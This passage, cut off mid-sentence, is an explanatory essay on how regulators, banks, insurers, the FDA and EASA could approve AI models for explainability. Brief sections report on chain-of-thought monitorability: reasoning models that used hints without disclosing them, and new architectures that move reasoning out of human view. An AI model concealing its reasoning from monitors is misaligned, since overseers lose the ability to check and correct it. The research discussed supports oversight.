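# Approving new AI model architectures for explainability and interpretability

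## What would be approved, and on what grounds

A company may need approval before it can use or sell an AI model. The approval might come from a public regulator, a banking supervisor, the company's own safety board or the operator of a platform that hosts other firms' models. These bodies usually judge a model on performance and safety, meaning how often it is wrong and what happens when it is. They could also consider its explainability and interpretability, roughly whether people can find out why it gave a particular answer and how it works inside. A body that took these criteria seriously would sometimes refuse a model that nobody understood well enough, even if it performed well.

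The question became pressing for general-purpose AI in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not need any public body's approval, even though a news report had just said that the model's new architecture let it do more of its reasoning where people could not see it. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that report for lay readers.

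### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts those weights until the outputs are good. A transformer that handles language first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. The model computes new activations for each question using the same weights. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

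Anyone with a copy of the model can print out its activations. The printout is of little use by itself, because the numbers are unlabeled and nobody designed them to stand for anything in particular.

Reasoning models also produce something much easier to read, a chain of thought written in ordinary text before the answer. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, backtracks, and tries 3 and 7. Each step is a run of tokens that the model takes as input when it computes the next step.

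The model needs this text for long reasoning because of its architecture. Within a single pass, information moves only from the first layer to the last, so the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps the model can take in sequence. To take more, it has to put an intermediate result into a token and run another pass with that token added to its input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in a standard transformer, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the chain of thought at some point. People can usually follow the chain of thought because the model learned from human language.

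Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. Some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, tokens could in principle take on meanings that human readers don't know, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The argument also depends on the architecture. Newer designs, such as looped transformers that run the same layers several times per token, allow more steps of computation between readable tokens.

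### Architecture, trained model, deployed system

A governing body could approve an architecture, a trained model or a deployed system. An architecture is the design of the computation (its operations, their order and their connections), which the developer fixes before training. A trained model is an architecture together with its weights. A deployed system is a trained model used for a particular job, together with the data it receives and the people and software that check it.

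Nubank, a large Latin American digital bank, uses a transformer to predict which customers will fail to repay. Its engineers call the model "GPT-like", after the family of models behind ChatGPT. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they turn a bank account into something like a text. For each transaction, one token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 bands, and others give the month, the day and the weekday. The written description follows in ordinary text tokens. The transformer learns by predicting the next token, as a chatbot does. The engineers then attach a small network that turns the model's final activations into a credit score.

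The bank uses the model for more than 100 million people. The industry usually relies on decision trees fed with hand-picked variables, a method Braithwaite and colleagues call "relatively interpretable". Yet a reviewer would ask very different questions about this model than about a chatbot. The credit scorer generates no text when it scores a customer, so it has no chain of thought to read. The main worry is that it might refuse people for bad or unlawful reasons. Approving "the transformer" would not answer a reviewer's questions about either product.

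One trained model can also end up in several deployed systems. Revolut, another digital bank, trained a transformer called PRAGMA on its customers' banking histories, then adapted it to credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting how much a customer will be worth to the bank (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026). An applicant refused a loan has a strong claim to reasons, and a customer whose future value the bank has estimated for its own planning has a much weaker one, even though the two predictions may share most of their weights.

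*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot's architecture does not determine whether its reasoning is legible. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one base model in two ways. For the version called R1-Zero, the company rewarded only correct final answers in the required format. R1-Zero's score on a well-known mathematics competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the company began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became more readable, though the language reward slightly reduced performance. Both versions had the same architecture, so a reviewer could not have told from it which one would be legible. The language reward acted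 only on the choice of words, however, so reasoning that is easy to read can still omit important steps.

The architecture still matters because it limits how much computation can happen between readable steps. Training then determines what the model does within that limit.

What counts as part of an architecture is debatable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses the same base transformer as the ordinary Gemma 4 model, but it drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, treat everything that happens when the model runs, including these rounds, as part of its architecture. The two designs would look identical on an application form that covered only the layers. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but warned that this might not hold for a successor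 trained differently.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval depends on an identifiable unit, the molecule, which the law helps to define. They count the difficulty of defining the product among the main reasons the same approach fits advanced AI badly.

### Explainable, interpretable, transparent, monitorable

A model is explainable to the extent that people can get true and usable reasons for its particular outputs. It is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it computes those outputs. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reduces explainability to the question "Why did the model make a particular decision?" and interpretability to "How does the model function internally?" Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a model, such as its design, training data or test results. Monitorability is a narrower property,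 which is how well an observer can tell what the model is doing by reading its chain of thought.

Official documents do not follow this usage. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to interpretability as defined above. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses it to mean that the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. The US standards institute, NIST, nearly swaps the two words. According to the essay *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*, NIST uses explainability for the mechanism and interpretability for what an output means in context. *An Analysis of the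 New EU AI Act* (2025) uses another set of definitions, in which transparency includes being understandable to people without technical training. Engels and colleagues use transparency for how well researchers can follow a model's internal steps. A rule that requires "explainable AI" without defining it could therefore lead a developer either to write explanatory letters to customers or to study the model's activations.

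Transparency needs to be distinguished from interpretability because disclosure gives researchers material to study but doesn't guarantee that they will understand the model. DeepSeek provided a good deal of transparency about R1 by publishing its weights and describing its training, but still nobody can give a full account of how the model computes its answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the task of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

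Suppose a lender uses a secret six-line scorecard that adds points for years in a job, subtracts points for a missed payment, and so on. The model is fully interpretable, because anyone who saw the card could work out a score by hand, but it is not transparent. Whether it is explainable in practice depends on who is asking, because the lender can give exact reasons for every refusal, while the applicant gets only those the lender chooses to share. A supervisor with the right to see the card could approve such a model in an afternoon.

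The hardest case is an explanation that reads well but is false. Suppose a model turns down a loan and gives low income as the reason, when its calculation in fact relied on the applicant's address. The model fails because explainability requires true reasons, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation cannot tell. Chatbots can also leave out what influenced their answers. *TRACE* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models used hints to reach an answer but disclosed them in their chains of thought less than half the time. Expert reviewers may be misled too. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which specialists trusted explanations that matched what they already believed, whereas lay people judged explanations by how accurately they represented the model.

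Collecting more outputs does not necessarily help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains why with algebra. Let p(o) be the distribution of everything on record, and let z be the hidden mechanism. A theory of the mechanism is a rule q(z | o), which gives the probability of each possible mechanism for a given record. The product p(o) × q(z | o) describes records and mechanism together, and summing it over all values of z gives p(o) again, whichever q one started from. Every theory therefore fits the record equally well, so choosing between them requires information from outside the record.

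In the loan example, if low incomes and certain addresses always went together in past applications, a reviewer could not tell from even ten million past decisions whether the model relied on income or address. A reviewer who can run the model could test this by changing the address, keeping the income the same and checking whether the score changes.

A chain of thought can be monitorable without being a complete and true account of the model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish two ways it can fail a monitor. It may omit relevant information (a failure of faithfulness), or include it in a form the monitor cannot read (a failure of legibility). Omissions do not always matter. If a model doing long multiplication skips the line 2 × 2 = 4, any monitor that can multiply will still follow. The OpenAI researchers conclude that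 full faithfulness is too strict a standard, and hard or impossible to measure. That seems right for catching misbehaviour, but monitorability would be a poor standard for the refused borrower, who wants the actual reason.

### What counts as approval

Many rules require companies to disclose information about their models to the authorities, but few of these rules create approval regimes. In an approval regime, a company may not use or sell a product until a governing body has reviewed evidence and given its approval. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the regulator's power to require tests works together with its power to refuse the product based on the results. Companies take the tests seriously because refusal is a real possibility.

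Without the power to refuse a model, a regulator is left with notification or documentation. A 2023 US executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but gave it no veto. Documentation rules require a company to record how a model works and keep the record available. An audit after release can uncover a problem and may lead to a recall, but by then people have been using the model. The European Union's AI Act is closer to approval because it requires certain high-risk systems to be assessed against standards before use, though Carpenter and Ezell still treat it as a different mechanism for controlling market entry.

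Recent American practice is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that, by its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Soon after the order, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new Claude models. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut the models down. It later brought back Claude Fable with tighter limits. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

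The description is partly right. The government could evidently stop a release, but by Londoño's own account it acted on verbal evidence, without the required testing or a public standard. A developer cannot tell what evidence would satisfy the government, and so has little reason to build a model that is easier to understand.

The bodies that might run an approval regime differ in what they can see and when. A public regulator has legal authority and typically first sees a product when its maker applies for approval. Financial supervisors work partly through the banks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidelines under which a bank's board should understand the models the bank relies on, and validators independent of the developers should check them. An AI developer's board can intervene earliest. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the loss of a readable chain of thought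 before adopting a new architecture, and publish their reasoning if they release the model. A platform operator can refuse to host a model but may know only what the supplier provides.

### Three things a reviewer would need

For each of these bodies, the problem is whether anyone can measure the property, whether they can do so in time, and whether the body itself can do it.

Measurement is the most basic difficulty. Ramachandram and colleagues observe that many regulations call for transparency, but few define a sufficient explanation or name a metric. An approval body can always invent a score, but the score is useful only if the models that do well on it are the ones people understand. A plausible test could reward the wrong thing, such as an explanation that is fluent but false.

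Refusing approval before training costs the developer little, but reviewers can examine only the architecture, which leaves much undetermined, as the DeepSeek models show. After training, reviewers can test far more, but the developer has spent the money and may already be using the model internally. Developers can also act during training. Korbak and colleagues propose that a developer could return to an earlier saved version of the model if monitorability declines, though this requires someone to be watching the training run.

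The approving body also needs access to the system and staff who can evaluate it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that regulators may be unable to judge a system's explainability without a full view of how it fits together, including the parts that outside suppliers provide. They also call on regulators to invest in training their staff to evaluate AI models. The board of an AI company has fewer of these problems, but it would be ruling on a product its own company has paid for and wants to sell.

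## Existing approval in banking, insurance, medicine and aviation

Reviewers in several industries can already reject a model, and some of them consider whether anyone can explain it. Banking is the fullest example. The law requires banks to get supervisors' approval for certain models, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has recently set out what it expects when such a model uses machine learning, in which a model learns from data instead of following rules that people wrote.

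### Why a bank needs permission for its own model

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses hit shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international rules that require capital of at least 8% of the bank's assets, after weighting each asset for risk. The bank can take the weights from a table in the rules or estimate the risk with its own model. A bank with €100 billion of loans needs €8 billion of capital if the table weights them at 100%, but only €4 billion if its model supports an average weight of 50%, before any floor that the rules impose.

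The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a year. The Basel formula converts it into capital by working out how many loans would fail in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. For a home loan, the capital needed per euro lent is

K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses after a default. R is fixed at 0.15 for home loans and reflects how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. N is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula subtracts PD because the bank covers its expected losses separately. If the bank would lose 25% of the loan, the formula gives capital of about 2.5% of the loan for a PD of 1%, and about 1.6% for a PD of 0.5%.

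A bank therefore gains from an overly optimistic model, at least until losses occur. The Bundesbank explained in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020) that supervisors have to approve these models because banks that use them depart from the standard rules and define their own methods. It opposed prior approval for other models because it thought this would hold back innovation and create a massive administrative burden. On that view, a bank could use machine learning to detect fraud without prior approval, but it would still have to control the risks.

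In the euro area, the ECB decides on the largest banks' applications to use internal models. Its guide to internal models (ECB, 2025) opens with the three articles of EU law that require its permission. They cover credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay. The ECB's supervisory teams also use the guide to assess banks' models.

An application takes years to prepare. According to iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a consultancy's detailed account of the guide, the bank's documentation must let an independent expert understand and replicate the model, staff who did not build the model must validate it, and internal auditors must review it separately. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), another consultancy's summary, adds that a bank needs three years of prior use before it can get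 approval for credit risk, and that its senior managers must understand the models they sign off.

Bank supervisors worried about opaque models long before machine learning became common. The Basel Committee warned in 2001, when it first proposed letting banks use their own credit models, that no one could have confidence in ratings from a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. EU law still requires a bank's management body to have a general understanding of its rating systems. Zanders, a risk consultancy, lists this among the requirements that machine learning makes harder to meet.

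Banks have mostly kept to familiar methods for their capital models. The European Banking Authority's *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) found that the credit models in use did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The Bundesbank's *Machine learning in risk models* (2022) reported hardly any machine learning in capital models, although some of the firms it consulted considered the methods highly promising.

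One exception is Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. Banks need permission for such use, so the case suggests that a supervisor can be satisfied. However, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention it only in a footnote and don't describe what the bank had to show about explainability, so other banks and regulators can learn little from it about how much explanation was enough.

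### What the ECB demands of machine learning

The ECB included its first section on machine learning in the revised guide of July 2025, after the industry asked for clarification. It kept the section's expectations when it updated the guide in June 2026. They apply to models that have many parameters, behave in highly non-linear ways or need a lot of training data. Such models are often harder to explain than traditional ones. The demands depend on how a bank uses machine learning. A bank that uses it only to prepare data would normally face lighter scrutiny than one that uses it to produce the ratings.

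A bank has to justify any extra complexity in a model by the improvement in performance. According to iason, the bank must also give a clear economic rationale for the model's structure and variables. For example, a bank might want to replace a formula containing 12 variables with a thousand decision trees that draw on 200 variables. Slightly better predictions might not be enough if the bank could not explain why, say, borrowers who pay their bills on a Tuesday should be safer than the rest.

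The bank's validators have to challenge the developers' choice. They compare the model with other approaches, vary the settings the developers chose by hand, and check whether the results depend on the random numbers used in training. They also test the model on borrowers and periods that were not in the training data, since a flexible model can fit old data closely and still predict badly. The records have to include the random seeds and, where relevant, the order of the training data, so that someone else could reproduce the model.

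When a model's complexity makes it hard to follow, the bank must use explanation tools that estimate how much each input contributes, both across all borrowers and for a single one. It must document why it chose those tools, what their limitations are and who the explanations are for. Many of the tools are themselves models, as Management Solutions points out, and they can be wrong too, so validators must review them at least once a year.

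The bank's validators need these explanations to find out where the model works badly and why its estimates differ from actual defaults. Before overruling a rating, a credit officer must understand what drives the model and consult the explanation tools. The bank must treat frequent overrides as a possible sign that the model is badly designed or too complex.

The ECB expects banks to treat a first move from a mainly traditional model to one based mainly on machine learning as a material change, which requires new permission. This is the closest banking comes to approving an architecture, because the change of method triggers a review even if the ratings hardly change. Later changes count as material if they significantly alter the ranking or distribution of the bank's exposures, and a bank may not split a large change into small ones to escape review. Retraining "can change everything overnight",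 as the Bundesbank warned in 2020, so a bank whose model updates itself must prevent material changes from taking effect automatically.

The ECB does not set a minimum score for explainability or specify how much extra accuracy justifies extra complexity. Much depends on the judgement of the supervisors who handle the case. Decisions on individual banks' models are largely confidential, so outsiders rarely learn why a model was rejected. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a clear line between explainable and unexplainable models is possible. They write that a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent".

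The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, tried to make that answer more precise. Writing for the authority, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) proposed four levels of explanation in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. The lowest, observation, covers what an algorithm is for and roughly how it works. Justification gives the reasons for its results. Approximation partly explains how it works, and replication is an analysis detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour and show that it works correctly. The right level depends on the audience and on how much harm a mistake could do. A customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan needs a justification, whereas an auditor examining a critical model may need to replicate it.

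The ACPR developed these ideas with a few volunteer firms, and in some workshops its data scientists reviewed the firms' source code and models. Dupont and colleagues also recommend tests that do not require an auditor to understand the model. The auditor can build a "challenger", a separate model for the same task, and compare it with the bank's model, or run the bank's model on a dataset the auditor has put together. A challenger can expose a model that performs badly or is needlessly complicated, but it cannot show whether the bank's explanation of its model is true.

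### Trading explanation for performance

A strict reading of current rules on model risk could exclude deep neural networks altogether. Supervisors generally want a firm to explain how its model arrived at an outcome, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model bought from an outside supplier unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Many firms would struggle to meet that standard. In a British survey, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

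Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that strict enforcement could deprive banks of better ways to measure risk. Citing Dutch authorities, they note that European capital rules call for results that are "plausible and intuitive", yet a machine-learning model may produce an estimate that looks odd but is closer to the truth. A supervisor who rejected every surprising result would lose some of what the model had learned, but accepting them all would leave no defence against a model that had learned something false.

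They suggest that supervisors first make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, using challenger models and a variety of scenarios. The more consequential step would be a waiver, under which a supervisor could accept a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. Where a failure could do serious damage, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly.

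Capital models are a harder case, because an error can leave the bank short of money to absorb losses. For these models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. The output floor in the current Basel rules limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Once fully phased in, it keeps total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standard table would give. The bank in the earlier example wanted to hold €4 billion instead of €8 billion, and the floor would make it hold €5.8 billion. A floor of 90% for opaque models would raise that to €7.2 billion.

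A floor is attractive to a supervisor because it limits the damage without anyone having to understand the model, but it also removes much of the benefit. With the floor at 90%, the bank saves €0.8 billion compared with the standard table, which may not cover the cost of years of development and validation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to keep an incentive to develop such models. A floor also doesn't correct a model that ranks borrowers wrongly, so the bank could hold enough capital in total and still lend too much to risky borrowers.

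The case for a waiver also depends on how well the bank can show that the model performs better. Defaults are rare in good years and cluster in bad ones, so a model trained during a long expansion may look excellent until the next recession. Banks hold capital to absorb losses in downturns, but a record of good predictions is weakest as evidence about those periods. That is also when understanding why the model rates certain borrowers as low-risk would be most useful.

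American supervisors have meanwhile reduced their demands. From 2011, their main guidance on model risk was what the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026, with guidance introduced in the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026). The new guidance still discusses testing, validation and governance, but a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The regulators excluded generative AI, which includes chatbots, and AI agents because they consider both new and fast-changing.

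The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk, which had called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI. For now, the main American guidance on model risk doesn't cover the types of model that are hardest to explain.

### Insurance prices

US states regulate insurance prices, and many require insurers to submit their rates for car or home insurance before charging them. Some states require prior approval, while others let insurers start using the rates but can object later. State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. To judge whether rates are unfairly discriminatory, a reviewer needs to know which customer characteristics raise the price.

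For years, reviewers could see fairly easily how each customer characteristic affected an insurance premium, because most insurers used generalized linear models. Typically, the insurer multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. A base of $600, a factor of 1.4 for a young driver and a factor of 0.9 for a safe car give a premium of $756. The reviewer can read the factor for young drivers, check whether the claims data support it and ask why it should be above 1.

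Newer pricing models often combine hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts customers with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the model adds up or averages the results. Such a model has no single factor for young drivers, because the effect of age may depend on the car, the postcode and the driver's record. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, first wrote its guidance on reviewing predictive models around linear ones, and later added an appendix for tree-based models. Reviewers can ask for the training settings instead of coefficients, along with a ranking of the variables by importance and plots of how the predicted cost changes as one variable changes.

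These substitutes give the reviewer less information. A plot that averages over all customers can hide a group for whom the effect is reversed, so a reviewer might approve a reasonable average and miss an unfair price for, say, young drivers in a few postcodes. The NAIC can provide technical help to states without their own specialists, but its guidance is advisory and each state makes its own decision. Disputes often end with the insurer answering a series of objections and then amending or withdrawing its filing.

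Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a more cautious option from a 2025 guidance paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. For example, an insurer could use a large set of decision trees to discover that age and engine size interact, then add that interaction to a linear model and submit the linear model for review. The regulator would see everything that sets the price, but the insurer would lose any accuracy that the linear model could not reproduce.

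### Medical software

In the United States, explainability helps determine whether some medical software needs approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely mainly on the software.

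A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the doctor the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the treatment guideline behind the suggestion. A neural network that reads hundreds of entries in a patient's record and returns only a risk score probably would not. The FDA's guidance, last revised in January 2026, recommends telling the professional about the software's inputs, development data and validation results, and explaining its logic in plain language. Urgent alarms generally fail the test because the professional doesn't have time to review their basis. In the 2026 revision, the FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

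Under this law, an opaque program goes to the FDA for review, and good clinical evidence can be enough for authorisation. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, the program correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Expert readers could establish the patients' true condition, which gave the FDA a reliable standard for checking the software.

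The exemption depends on what a clinician could review, but a busy clinician may accept a recommendation without looking at the reasons given for it. If the developer generates those reasons with a separate tool after training, they may also not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

The FDA can also approve some changes to a model in advance. The maker of an approved device normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since a change in the law in 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker might propose to retrain a scan-reading model on images from new hospitals and to release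 an update only if accuracy stays above an agreed level. Changes within the plan need no further approval, so the FDA in effect approves a range of models that have not yet been trained.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators have traditionally relied on developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement in the software's specification, and on reviewers to check that nothing is missing or unexplained. This method does not work for neural networks, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence could replace this tracing.

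EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with a person as a team. It leaves more autonomous systems, and models that keep learning in service, for later work. EASA has separate explainability objectives for the people who build, certify and investigate a system and for those who use it in operation. For the first group, the applicant must identify who needs explanations, what they need to know and which methods will provide it. The system must also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened before an accident.

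A pilot needs a much shorter explanation, in time to act on it. For example, a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image might outline the runway on a display and warn the pilot when haze takes the image outside the conditions the developers trained the model for. Near the ground, this is more useful than a full account of how the network weighted each pixel. Engineers may want that account afterwards, particularly if the outline was in the wrong place.

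EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance, which the agency began turning into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025. Few regulators separate their objectives by audience as carefully as EASA does, but it has far less experience applying them than bank supervisors have with capital models.

### What makes these reviews workable

In each of these industries, the reviewer judges a model for a stated use. For example, a bank asks to use a model for a certain class of loans, and approval covers only that use. The reviewer can therefore list the main ways the model might fail and decide who needs an explanation and what it should cover.

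Reviewers in these fields can also check a model's outputs against the facts, sometimes quickly and sometimes only after years. Borrowers repay or default, drivers make claims, specialists confirm a diagnosis, and the runway's position is known. If an explanation turns out to be misleading, the reviewer still has the record of results.

An older method usually provides a baseline as well. Banks compare machine learning with conventional credit models, and insurance reviewers are familiar with linear pricing models. Many medical devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison is weakest in aviation, where a vision system may do a job that pilots previously did by eye.

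A general-purpose language model has no single job of this kind. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and advise somebody about a rash, and much of that work has no agreed right answer to check against later. The developer can compare the model with its previous version on a set of tests, but a reviewer cannot infer from a better score how it will behave in uses that nobody tested. The reviewer would have to rely much more on understanding the model itself, because outcomes would provide less evidence.

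## Requiring models simple enough to understand

A governing body could approve only inherently interpretable models, whose structure can be read as their explanation. Examples include short scorecards and small decision trees. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for such a rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs just as well. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

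Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned a model with only three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models made each kind of error at similar rates. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of the entries on a 130-item form are wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

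Rudin's rule works only if a sufficiently accurate interpretable model exists, somebody finds it, and the people who read it understand it.

### What counts as readable

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency in models. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability, a weaker standard, requires only that each input, number and calculation have a meaning people can grasp, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The paper also considers whether people understand the training method, for example whether they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

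No type of model passes these tests at every size. Lipton argues that a huge linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree 20 levels deep checks at most 20 conditions for any one applicant, who could easily follow that path. But the tree can have about a million endpoints, and a reviewer would have to consider them all.

The obvious meaning of part of a model can also be wrong. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reviewer who saw only a positive weight could draw the dangerous conclusion that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

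Readability is still valuable because people can notice problems in a model that its accuracy would hide. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who saw "asthma lowers risk" written in the model would probably object.

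### Whether an accurate simple model exists

Rudin's main argument that such models exist concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It is the set of all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

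F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 21% wrong. When that set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The formal version of this argument requires the further assumption that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones.

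Semenova and colleagues tested decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 datasets. In every case, added complexity reduced the error at first and then stopped helping much, while the share of models nearly as good as the best one shrank. A developer could use that turning point to decide how complex a model needs to be. However, a decision tree that stops improving after five levels may still be less accurate than a neural network.

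Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems, where identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, and no model can predict that difference from the files. On such problems, a complex model is likely to learn chance patterns in its training data, so a simpler one can perform as well. Recognising a chair in a photograph is different because the right answer does not vary by chance. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language.

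She also wrote that such networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. Recent results on tables of data weaken that claim. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public ranking of methods based on 51 datasets, chosen by hand to represent real prediction tasks. By November 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026), tabular foundation models held the top places. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables. On average, the best method for each dataset had about 17% lower error than LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

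On a separate collection of 98 classification datasets, the best method's error averaged 31% lower than a carefully tuned linear model's. The reduction is relative, so an error of 10% would fall to 6.9%. A regulator might accept the linear model's higher error for a parole decision but not for a cancer test.

Other interpretable models can also be more accurate than a linear model. Additive models give each input its own curve and add up the results, so that predicted risk can rise with age and then level off. More flexible versions add terms for pairs of inputs. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared several designs on bicycle rentals, where inputs interact strongly. The linear model had a typical error of about 142 rentals and an additive model about 100. Adding pairs reduced the error to about 49, roughly a third of the linear model's.

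The rule therefore depends on what a governing body means by "the same level of performance". The body would need to set a tolerance for each use, much like θ in the definition, based on how much harm the extra errors could do.

### Who has to find it

Rudin makes the organisation selling a black box responsible for looking for an interpretable alternative. If someone else later produced an equally accurate interpretable model, the seller could be held accountable, perhaps for false advertising. This is sensible, since the seller has the data and stands to profit. But the seller also has a reason not to search hard, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that developers could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it to the public.

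A careful search can be difficult. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)
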